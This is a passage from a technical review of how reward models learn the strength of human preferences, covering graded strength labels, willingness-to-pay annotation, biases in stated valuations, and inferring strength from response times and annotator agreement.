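HelpSteer2-Preference was the first paper to compare the losses on the same prompts and responses. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, starting either from the language model itself or from the regression model that predicts helpfulness. The scores are averages over RewardBench's four categories.

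| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model alone scored 93.0, so only the multiplier improved on it. An advantage of about one point is modest, especially since Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. They also note that annotators probably make more mistakes when a preference is slight, so giving those comparisons less weight reduces the influence of wrong labels. This would explain the advantage without relying on the size of the gaps.

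Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal loss with the three hand-tuned ones, using three smaller language models and both HelpSteer datasets. These are the averages over the six combinations, with RM-Bench as a second test of ranking:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Multiplier | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal (symmetric thresholds) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

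The ordinal loss has the best averages, but it beat all three alternatives in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Chance may explain much of the rest, because single runs seem to vary by as much as the losses differ. In Afsharrad and colleagues' test with shifted labels, the RewardBench average was lower with three-quarters of the labels shifted (80.8%) than with all of them shifted (84.6%), although shifting more labels can't have made them better. The multiplier's advantage over the margin also reversed on HelpSteer2 with the Llama model, where the multiplier scored 75.7% and the margin 80.2%.

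Two other results from Afsharrad and colleagues seem to concern the size of gaps. The first compares the errors of the ordinal model and a plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.50 on average, against 3.83 for the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But each figure is in its own model's units, and the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. On held-out data in a related run, its preferred responses scored roughly 0 to 2 and its rejected ones −1 to −2. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on pairs it gets wrong by its typical gap on pairs it gets right. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 for the plain model to 282 for the ordinal model, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on units.

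On validation data from HelpSteer3, the model predicted the exact strength label about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. A model could reach the 85% without any information about strength, by picking the right winner in 85% of pairs and always guessing "better". If A wins, the grade must be "slightly better", "better" or "much better", so that guess is never more than one grade off. The 55% is more informative because it requires telling the grades apart.

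The model did worse on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, predicting the exact grade for 30% and coming within one grade for 72.5%. Judging by the frequency of grades in that dataset, answering "no preference" every time would come within one grade for about 55% of pairs, so the model does learn something about strength. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses. Those came within one grade at most 49% of the time, less often than the constant answer, so either the rewards must be learned together with the thresholds or the later fitting was poor.

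A model can predict every grade and still get the sizes of the gaps between responses wrong. If the true gaps for the three grades were 1, 2 and 30, a model with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and thresholds between them would predict every grade.

### Language models trained with strength labels

To test whether a better reward scale produces a better language model, researchers could train the same language model from several reward models that differ only in their loss. Wang and colleagues came close in 2024, but for reinforcement learning they used only their best reward model, trained with the multiplier, and an earlier regression model with different training data. They did not use a reward model trained with the plain or the margin loss. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only reward models, not language models trained from them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report reward models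 that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the best earlier result, but the models compared had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strength labels.

The closest evidence comes from DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons directly and can take a margin or a multiplier in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer2-Preference using plain DPO, DPO with a margin and DPO with a multiplier. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the plain version won 40.4% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the margin and 41.0% for the multiplier, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On a set of harder prompts, the three were within 0.3 points of each other. Changing the training algorithm made a much larger difference, as two reinforcement learning methods using the same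 reward model reached 43.8% and 57.6% on AlpacaEval.

Khorasani and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on HelpSteer3, with margins proportional to the grade. A separate reward model judged the answers to 800 prompts. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, the margin version won 50.6% of the time against plain DPO, which is no better than even. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it won 54.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%).

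Khorasani and colleagues did better by also estimating how noisy each prompt is. Since most prompts have only one pair, they trained a small network to estimate the noise from features of the prompt, and limited its estimates to between half and twice the typical level. They also divided each response's score by its length. This version of the 8-billion-parameter model won 65.3% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.6% when the noise was fixed at the same level for every prompt. Both versions used strength labels, so the difference comes from treating prompts differently. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the network may have learned something other than annotators' noise, such as how hard a prompt is. They also trained each model only once.

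All of these tests give every win the same weight, whatever the prompt. A language model that became slightly worse on ten limericks but avoided one dangerous medical error would lose ten comparisons and win one. So if strength labels taught a model to make that trade, its win rate would go down.

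## Asking annotators what an improvement is worth in money

A developer can't tell from grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" how many slightly worse limericks one dangerous medical error outweighs. One proposal is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If an annotator would pay $0.50 to improve a limerick and $20 to correct a drug dose, the correction is worth as much as 40 improved limericks.

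Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that choices alone can't always identify the best model, propose asking annotators what an improvement is worth in money, because money has a zero (an improvement nobody would pay for) and a unit that annotators already know. They assume that every dollar is worth the same to a person. If each dollar after the first hundred were instead twice as painful to give up, an annotator would pay $100 for an improvement worth 100 of the first dollars but only $200 for one worth 300 of them, so a ratio of 3 would become a ratio of 2. This distortion matters most for grave medical errors, where an annotator's savings may limit the answer. Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't make different people's dollars comparable, since $5 may mean little to one annotator and a lot to another.

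### From stated sums to rewards

If an annotator would pay w to move from response y to response y′, the loss for that pair is

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

Training minimizes the total of these squared errors, so it pushes every reward gap toward the stated sum. Like soft labels, this prevents saturation. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, maximizing the resulting reward always finds the best model the developer can train. They assume that the stated sums are the true values.

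Squared error gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If nine annotators value an improvement at $1 and a tenth at $100, the best-fitting gap is the average of the ten answers, $10.90. A scale with a top grade would have limited how extreme the tenth answer could be.

Research on juries suggests that inconsistent answers in money are common. In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade found that people judged a company's misconduct fairly uniformly on a scale from 0 to 6, but set extremely erratic penalties in dollars. Sunstein explains that people have no clear sense of what different dollar amounts mean, so the awards of one group of 12 people don't predict another group's well.

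The median amount from a large group is more reliable than one person's answer. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, describe an experiment with 28 such cases and about 107 people per question. The median awards ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the average ratings of deserved punishment, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But a developer who has one annotator per pair must rely on a single person's amount, which is erratic.

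### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to label over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the annotators picked the better response and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they never actually had to pay. They reported that stating a sum made each label take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

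Some of the numbers in the dataset are not sums of money, because Whitfill and Slocum also had annotators set one reference improvement at 1 and value the others relative to it. This method is close to magnitude estimation. They included both kinds of answer to make the dataset larger.

Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation to make annotators comparable. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem allows one constant for the whole dataset, and this procedure uses a different one for each annotator. Suppose one annotator values three medical corrections at $10, $20 and $30, and another values three improvements to poems at $1, $2 and $3. The division makes the two sets of labels identical, so the best improvement to a poem counts as much as the most important medical correction,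 which asking for dollar values was supposed to prevent.

The division preserves the zero and the ratios between one annotator's sums. As with standardized grades, losing the common unit does little harm if all the annotators label a similar mix of prompts. We can't tell from the training data whether they did, because only one annotator labeled each pair. Several people labeled a small separate set and agreed about 67% of the time. That figure seems to be the rate at which they preferred the same response, so it doesn't measure how far apart their sums were.

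Whitfill and Slocum argue that the values contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they cluster more tightly around the middle than they would in a logistic distribution. This clustering is not evidence against the model, because the model describes how choices vary on a single pair and doesn't restrict how many pairs have large or small gaps.

They also give an example of a high value and a low one. In the first pair, valued at 6.34 after rescaling, the rejected response was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In the second, valued at 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family". The order is sensible, but annotators using three grades would surely have separated these two pairs as well.

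### Whether the sums add up

The best evidence for asking for sums of money comes from an experiment in which annotators could judge whole models, because the two models in each test differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, annotators chose the better response and said how much money the improvement was worth. They then chose between the models. Each training method adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture of the two, and it succeeded if the model that annotators preferred got more than half.

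With so little to adjust, ordinary DPO favors the model that wins on more prompts, while the money version favors the model with the larger total of stated dollar amounts. If model 1 wins two prompts by $1 each and model 2 wins the third by $10, ordinary DPO picks model 1 and the money version picks model 2.

The money method picked the model the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 tests, and DPO did in 83.3%. In the 48 tests where the two methods disagreed, the money method scored 91.7% and DPO 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods got credit when the annotator had no preference, which implies 12 ties. In the other 36 tests, the money method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. So when the stated sums implied that one prompt outweighed the other two, the annotator's overall choice usually agreed with the sums.

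This is evidence that people can report something about the strength of their preferences that their choices leave out. But an annotator who had just typed $1, $1 and $10 could have chosen by adding them up or trying to be consistent with them. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may make the advantage look larger than it is. They didn't test graded labels. Coding "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3 might have predicted the choices equally well, so the result supports asking about strength more than it supports asking in dollars.

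### Training on the sums

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators and labeled each pair with the exact difference between its scores for the two responses. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on these differences reached a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which response won. Its reward after 2,000 steps was higher than the other model's after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that money labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. That would follow if the amounts people gave were as accurate as the reward model's labels, but the experiment included no human reports.

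The third experiment used the annotators' own labels to train the same language model:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by an AI model's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
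| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on sums did worse on style and better on substance, which is the pattern the method is meant to produce. The second row is weak support because it scores the models with the same annotators' sums that one of them was trained on. In the AI model's ratings, which are more independent, the advantage was 3 points.

Both models were close to chance on the first measure, and the results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty for drift. With a tenth of that weight, the model trained on sums gave the preferred response 65.0% of the time, and the other model did so 50.0% of the time. With two and a half times the weight, both fell to 34.0%. A difference of a few points at one setting is therefore weak evidence, but the model trained on sums was ahead on both weighted measures at all three settings.

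Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins. If they used the benchmark's original 500 prompts, the difference is about 30 wins against 19, and chance could plausibly explain it. Like the win rates for strength labels, Arena-Hard counts every prompt equally.

They also report that the model trained on sums predicted held-out sums with 55.9% less squared error than the model trained on choices. Some of this difference may come from how well each model's predictions match the units of the held-out sums. In training, they rescaled the sums to have the same spread as the values from Bradley-Terry models, which roughly aligns the units. But a model trained with squared error also learns to make smaller predictions when it is unsure, and DPO doesn't teach that.

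Suppose both models' predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the sums and are right on average. If one model's predictions are scaled as well as possible, its error is 91% of the variance of the sums. If the other model's predictions are spread 1.4 times as widely as the sums, its error is 212% of that variance. The first model's error is 57% lower, although the two sets of predictions are equally informative. Comparing the correlations would have been a fairer test.

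### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists have long asked people to value things that have no market price, such as clean lakes. They call the difference between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few extreme results raised the mean to 2.60. Whitfill and Slocum cite this work to justify not charging their annotators, and the median gives them some support.

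Other reviews differ on the size of the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, found that stated sums were twice the actual ones, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* found that they were 3.2 times the actual ones.

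The bias does harm when people overstate the value of some improvements by a larger factor than that of others. Doubling every sum would only change the unit of reward. According to Murphy and colleagues, stated sums of $10 are about right, while stated sums of $32.50 are twice what people would pay. An improvement valued at $32.50 would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much as one valued at $10, rather than 3.25 times. Their simplest published equation implies that people overstate the two sums by factors of about 2.0 and 2.7, which makes the true ratio about 2.5.

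Part of this trend is automatic, because exaggeration itself makes the stated sums larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt measured how overstatement changes with a product's value and found only weak evidence that it grows. Their estimate was an increase of 0.02% per dollar, which would hardly matter for improvements worth a few dollars.

Survey designers can reduce the bias by reminding people of their budgets or warning them that such answers tend to be too high. Across nine studies that tried some correction, the median ratio was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it.

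Another option is to have annotators pay real money. In the method that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a person states the most they would pay for a product, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated sum, the person must buy at that price. Overstating risks paying too much and understating risks missing a good purchase, so it is best to state the true amount. But the buyer has to want the product. An annotator who grades responses to a stranger's question about a drug has no use for the correct dose and might honestly offer nothing. The method would suit users who judge responses to their own questions.

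### Arbitrary amounts with stable proportions

Even real purchases don't guarantee that a sum is meaningful. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. These digits have nothing to do with a product's value, but students with high numbers offered far more:

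| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $7.45 | 1.9 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $15.82 | 2.2 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $29.46 | 2.1 |

More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball. The average difference between the two sums varied by a factor of four between groups, but the sum for the keyboard stayed at about twice the sum for the trackball. The arbitrary number seems to have multiplied all of a student's sums by about the same factor.

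This is the best argument for dividing by each annotator's spread, since the division removes such a factor. Losing a common unit that depends on arbitrary numbers also matters little. But the developer is then relying on proportions within each person's answers, and comparing annotators who label different subjects is as hard as it is with any other scale.

Practice may not remove the influence of the first sum a person considers. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant sound and asked, in nine rounds with real money, what payment they would need to hear it again. People first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. An annotator's first sum, or an example in the guidelines, could affect thousands of labels in the same way. If annotators start afresh with each new subject, the factor that scales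 their sums could differ between medical and poetry prompts, and dividing by each person's overall spread would not remove that difference.

### Insensitivity to scope

Stated sums can also fail to grow in proportion to the benefit. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade cite a survey that asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture one exhausted bird and report how strongly they feel about it. In their view, a stated sum expresses an attitude, much as a rating does. When they ranked 37 public issues by stated sums and by three kinds of rating, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.84.

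Defenders of such surveys blame poor technique, or argue that people have limited incomes and other good causes to support. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small for income to matter and that reminding people of alternatives changes their answers little. Defenders also cite a study in which people did respond to scope, but those people offered only about four times as much ($15.23 versus $3.78) to remove a drinking-water risk that was 600 times larger.

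Annotators have an advantage over the people in the bird survey because they value many improvements in a row, and people take quantity into account when it varies from one question to the next. But they tend to add its effect to that of their other feelings when they should multiply. Suppose a prompt has an importance of 10, and a quality gap of 1 is worth $10. A gap of 3 should then be worth $30. An annotator who adds importance and quality would give amounts in the ratio of 11 to 13, so the tripled improvement would look only 18% larger.

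People also judge an issue against others of its kind unless something prompts a wider comparison. When each issue came first, people rated damage to coral reefs as more important than a rise in a cancer among the elderly (3.78 against 3.24 on a rating scale). When the cancer came straight after the reefs, its rating rose to 4.26. In a second group, the average sum for the cancer issue rose from $69 to $109. An annotator who sees only limericks may price each one against other limericks. Mixing subjects should help annotators use money as a common scale, as it does with grades.

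### Fixed budgets and lotteries

A developer can force comparisons between subjects by giving annotators a fixed budget to divide among several improvements. Whitfill and Slocum use such a budget to illustrate their proposal, but the instructions they describe don't mention one, and they leave testing it to future work.

When annotators divide a fixed budget among improvements, the amount they give each one depends on the others in the batch. Suppose an annotator divides $100 in proportion to the gaps. An improvement of 4 gets $20 if all the gaps in the batch add up to 20, but only $10 if they add up to 40. Including the same reference pair in every batch would correct this, because the developer could express every other amount as a multiple of that pair's. A budget also doesn't ensure that people multiply factors that they should multiply. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment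 in which people decided how much of a $40 donation to divert to a threatened species, and the appeal of the species and the size of its decline still had additive effects.

If the money determines how much influence each pair has on training, annotators who want the best model also have a reason to spend their whole budget on the most important pair. Quadratic pricing removes that incentive by charging 1 credit for one vote, 4 for two, 9 for three and so on. An annotator with 25 credits and two improvements worth 3 and 4 does best by buying three votes for the first (9 credits) and four for the second (16 credits), so the votes are proportional to what the improvements are worth.

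Skalse and colleagues considered lotteries, which are gambles that don't have to involve money. A developer could offer an annotator a choice between a guaranteed improvement to a poem and some chance of correcting a drug dose. If the annotator is indifferent when the chance is 10%, the correction is worth ten times as much as the improvement to the poem. This method doesn't assume that a dollar keeps the same value, and the annotator's wealth doesn't matter.

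The calculation works only if people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. *The ordinal utility argument against effective altruism*, a forum post, cites the Allais paradox as evidence that they often don't. In the usual version, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These choices conflict, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option.

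People seem to give extra weight to certain outcomes. An annotator who did this would require a higher chance of correcting the dose, perhaps 20%, before giving up the certain better poem, and the correction would then look five times as valuable as the poem instead of ten. Both improvements could be made uncertain, for example by offering a 50% chance of the better poem against a 5% chance of the correct dose, but annotators would then have to judge small probabilities accurately.

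## Inferring strength from response times and agreement

A developer may be able to infer how strong a preference is without asking. When one response is much better than another, annotators tend to choose it quickly and to agree with each other. Measuring speed and agreement avoids relying on each annotator's own rule about when to say "much better". But annotators may also be quick and unanimous about differences that hardly matter.

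### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists usually explain the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, rises with evidence for response A and falls with evidence for response B. It drifts toward the better response at a rate v, equal to the gap in quality between the two, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the tally reaches a threshold a, or B when it reaches −a. Cautious people have a higher threshold, so they take longer and make more consistent choices.

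The model gives a formula for the choice and another for the average time it takes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × (share choosing A − share choosing B)

The first is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2av. The second leaves out the time people spend reading the responses and pressing a key. With a threshold of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Gap | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
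|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices are informative when the gap is small. It would take a great many choices to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 4, since at a gap of 4 only about one person in 3,000 chooses B. But the average response time falls by half between a gap of 2 and a gap of 4. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product, but skip faster when they like a product less.

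Rearranging the second formula gives the relation that most of the recent methods use:

v / a = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time

Noise doesn't appear in this relation, so response times could in theory distinguish a large gap from an easy choice, which choices alone can't do. In the earlier example of shared thresholds, a spelling correction had a gap of 1 and a medical correction a gap of 4, but 88% of people would choose the better response in both cases because medical judgments were noisier. If everyone has the same threshold, the model implies that people decide the medical comparison in a quarter of the time they take for the spelling comparison.

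That is hard to believe. People would probably take longer over the medical comparison, because they have to find the error and because a mistake could be serious. Under the relation, the medical correction would then have the smaller gap. The drift seems to depend on how easily people can see a difference as well as on how much the difference matters to them.

### Response times and judged differences

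*A Theory of Comparative Response Times and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum and Jou, 1990) tested whether a single scale could explain both how quickly people choose and how large they say a difference is. Thirty students memorized the names and personalities of seven imaginary men, from "malicious and cruel" to "honest and understanding". They rated how much more likeable one man was than another on a scale from −9 to 9. In a separate task, they saw two names and pressed a key as quickly as they could to show which man they liked more or, in another set of trials, which they liked less.

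Students chose between the most and least likeable men nearly a second faster, on average, than between two men who were next to each other in the ranking. A second experiment, with 22 students, described each man with at least two traits. When both men were loyal, but one was understanding and the other obnoxious, the average rated difference was 4.48 and students took 1.8 seconds to pick the more likeable man. When both were malicious, the average rated difference for the same contrast was 3.00 and students took 3.0 seconds.

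But the times did not depend only on the gap. Students were also faster when a man was near either end of the scale, and their speed depended on whether the question was about liking more or liking less. Birnbaum and Jou therefore used this formula:

time = constant + (mᵢ × mⱼ) / |sᵢ − sⱼ|

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the likeableness of the two men, on the same scale used to explain the ratings. The m values describe how slowly people respond to each man, and they depend on whether the question is who is more likeable or who is less likeable. In the first experiment, the fitted values put the "practical" man 1.71 points above the "changeable" one, and the formula predicts that people take 3.0 seconds to choose who is more likeable. The "honest and understanding" man is only 1.20 points above the "loyal" one, yet the predicted time is shorter, at 1.5 seconds. It rises to 2.1 seconds when the question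 is who is less likeable.

With these adjustments, one scale of likeableness explained 94% to 99% of the variation in each set of answers. This is good evidence that response times contain information about the size of a difference, although the adjustments make the model flexible, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. The adjustments would be hard to estimate for language model responses, because a response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison, while each man appeared in many.

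### Recent methods for learning from response times

The method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* averages choices and response times over repeated presentations of the same pair. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and times, it identified people's favorite options more reliably than a method that used only choices. The researchers simulated each person's answers from a drift-diffusion model fitted to that person, so the simulated data matched the method's assumptions. They caution that crowdworkers may not pay steady attention, which would make their response times less reliable.

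Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the need to repeat each comparison by predicting a pair's average response time from its features. They designed their loss function so that small errors in this prediction hardly affect the learned rewards. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, they prove that the error from training on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but far more slowly when response times are included. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. They note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text, whereas researchers often treat it as constant for images.

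Response times could also help when users disagree. In the earlier example of pooled choices, 20% of users prefer A ten times as strongly as the other 80% prefer B, yet each response wins half the comparisons. The first group chooses A 99.3% of the time, and the second chooses B 62% of the time. If both groups have the same threshold, the drift-diffusion model implies that the first group chooses about two and a half times as fast. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives faster choices more weight and proves that, with enough data, this recovers the average preference even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, an annotator who rushes could be mistaken for one with strong preferences.

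They tested the method on nearly 14,000 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. They wanted to estimate the average weight people gave to money and to delay, without knowing who had made which choice. The estimate from choices and response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone (an angle of roughly 3.6 degrees instead of 6.5). This is a small improvement on an already good estimate. The target was also an average of estimates made from each person's choices, so the test gives little evidence about whether response times measure something that choices miss.

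Other work also suggests that response times carry information about preferences, but it is no closer to the comparison of long texts. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times helped predict choices in the same payment experiment. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues mathematically that response times can let a model adapt to new people's preferences when choices alone would not be enough.

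### Ranking comparisons within a group

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for comparing strength labels only within one annotator, also works with response times or any other signal of strength. A developer first groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator. The developer then ranks the comparisons within each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to those nearer the top.

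Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with four comparisons:

| Comparison | Preferred response | Response time | Example of a learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | A₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| A₂ and B₂ | A₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| A₃ and B₃ | B₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| A₄ and B₄ | B₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | – | – | 0 |

Each gap is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The anchor is an artificial item placed last in the ranking with a fixed gap of 0, so a comparison ranked above it should have a positive gap, meaning that the reward model gives the preferred response the higher reward.

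The loss treats the ranking as a series of draws without replacement, in which an item with gap g is drawn with a probability proportional to e^g. The first comparison is drawn first with probability e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.9 + e^0.5 + e^0), or 0.41. The probabilities of the next three draws are 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 4.3%. If the reward model had the four gaps in the opposite order, the probability would be 0.7%. Training changes the rewards to make the ranking more probable. (The second and third comparisons took equally long, so their order in the example is arbitrary. In practice, the method puts ties in separate rankings.)

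Only the order of the times matters. If the four comparisons had taken 1.2, 10, 11 and 60 seconds, the ranking and the loss would be the same. A developer therefore doesn't need a formula to convert seconds into strength, or a correction for annotators who work slowly. If a group contains only one comparison, that comparison is ranked only against the anchor, and its loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

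However, one ranking doesn't determine the size of the gaps. Multiplying all four gaps by 10 raises the probability of the ranking from 4.3% to 71%, so minimizing the loss keeps widening the gaps, as plain Bradley-Terry training does when a preference is unanimous. Many overlapping rankings can narrow down the relative sizes, because a consistent order of differences determines an interval scale if there are enough items.

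### Testing whether the learned gaps are right

Accuracy only measures whether a reward model prefers the right response, so Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure for the gaps between rewards, the Pearson distance correlation. They take random pairs of items and calculate the correlation between the true and learned gaps, ignoring which item is better. A result of 1 means that the learned gaps increase linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

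In simulations with 50 comparisons, the drift-diffusion model generated choices and response times, and the comparisons were split among five groups that worked at different speeds. ResponseRank reached an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for Bradley-Terry training. Ranking all comparisons together, regardless of group, reduced ResponseRank's correlation to 0.33. With a different model of choice, in which response times were less noisy, ResponseRank reached 0.68 and Bradley-Terry 0.53.

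A reward model can get a gap badly wrong and still have a high correlation with the true gaps. If three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 30 and the reward model gives them gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.88. The measure also requires the true gaps, which nobody knows for real responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and using its gaps as the true ones when testing models trained on less data. But a reward model would then count as accurate if it reproduced gaps based on how often judges choose one response over another, even where those gaps misrepresent how much an improvement matters.

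### Three signals in the same dataset

Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals of preference strength on real preferences: agreement between annotators, stated strength and response time. They used the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 crowdworkers provided four annotations for each pair of responses, and which records the stated strength of each preference and the time each annotation took. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair, and added rankings based on each signal. They repeated this with 30 random seeds, each with its own training-test split. RewardBench 2 is a newer benchmark of whether reward models prefer better responses.

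| Signal used for the rankings | Average RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random | 47.7% |

Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this small gain to noise in the labels and to the many comparisons left unranked because annotators called more preferences slight than clear. The result is therefore weak evidence against strength labels in general, and even weaker evidence against labels with more grades.

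Rankings based on response times did no better than random rankings, and both did worse than using no rankings. The recorded time included reading and choosing, but also rating the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating the strength of the preference and justifying it. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05 when times were compared only among texts of similar length.

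The students in Birnbaum and Jou's experiment had memorized everything they needed and answered in a few seconds, so a difference of one second was large. If an annotator needs two minutes to read two responses, a one-second difference in decision time is hard to detect. Kaufmann and colleagues think response times might work better with simpler annotation tasks. A developer could also start timing after the annotator has finished reading, but by then the annotator may already have decided.

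The benchmark gain from agreement shows that the rankings helped the reward models, but not that the models learned the right gaps. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even random rankings did better than Bradley-Terry training (72.2% against 70.9%), apparently because they reduced overfitting. Stopping the Bradley-Terry training a third earlier did better still, at 74.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a language model. They trained agents on simulated control tasks, using true differences in reward as the signal. ResponseRank usually did better, but the experiments were small and many of the differences in performance were within the margin of error.

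### The cost and meaning of agreement

Agreement is mostly a measure of how often people choose one response over the other when several of them judge the same pair. The score in this experiment also used the preference strengths they stated. It averaged four judgments, counting a clear preference for response A as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with preferences for response B counted as negative. Two clear preferences and one slight preference for A, with one slight preference for B, give (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.5. Four slight preferences for A also give 0.5.

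The result suggests that developers who already have several labels per pair should keep the disagreements instead of reducing them to a majority vote. How they use the disagreements also matters. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss, the benchmark score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.314). The rankings also require strength values with fairly little noise. Shuffling half the values lowered the score below the Bradley-Terry baseline, unless each ranking contained only two comparisons.

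A developer with a fixed budget for labels and plenty of prompts would probably do better to label new pairs than to pay for repeated labels. Training with agreement needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry training on the full dataset, but each pair had four labels, so it took about 2.8 times as many labels. Labeling a quarter of the pairs four times takes as many labels as labeling every pair once. Agreement scored 37.7% with a fifth of the pairs and 41.2% with three-tenths, far below the 52.6% from labeling every pair once. The smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, which may exaggerate the difference.

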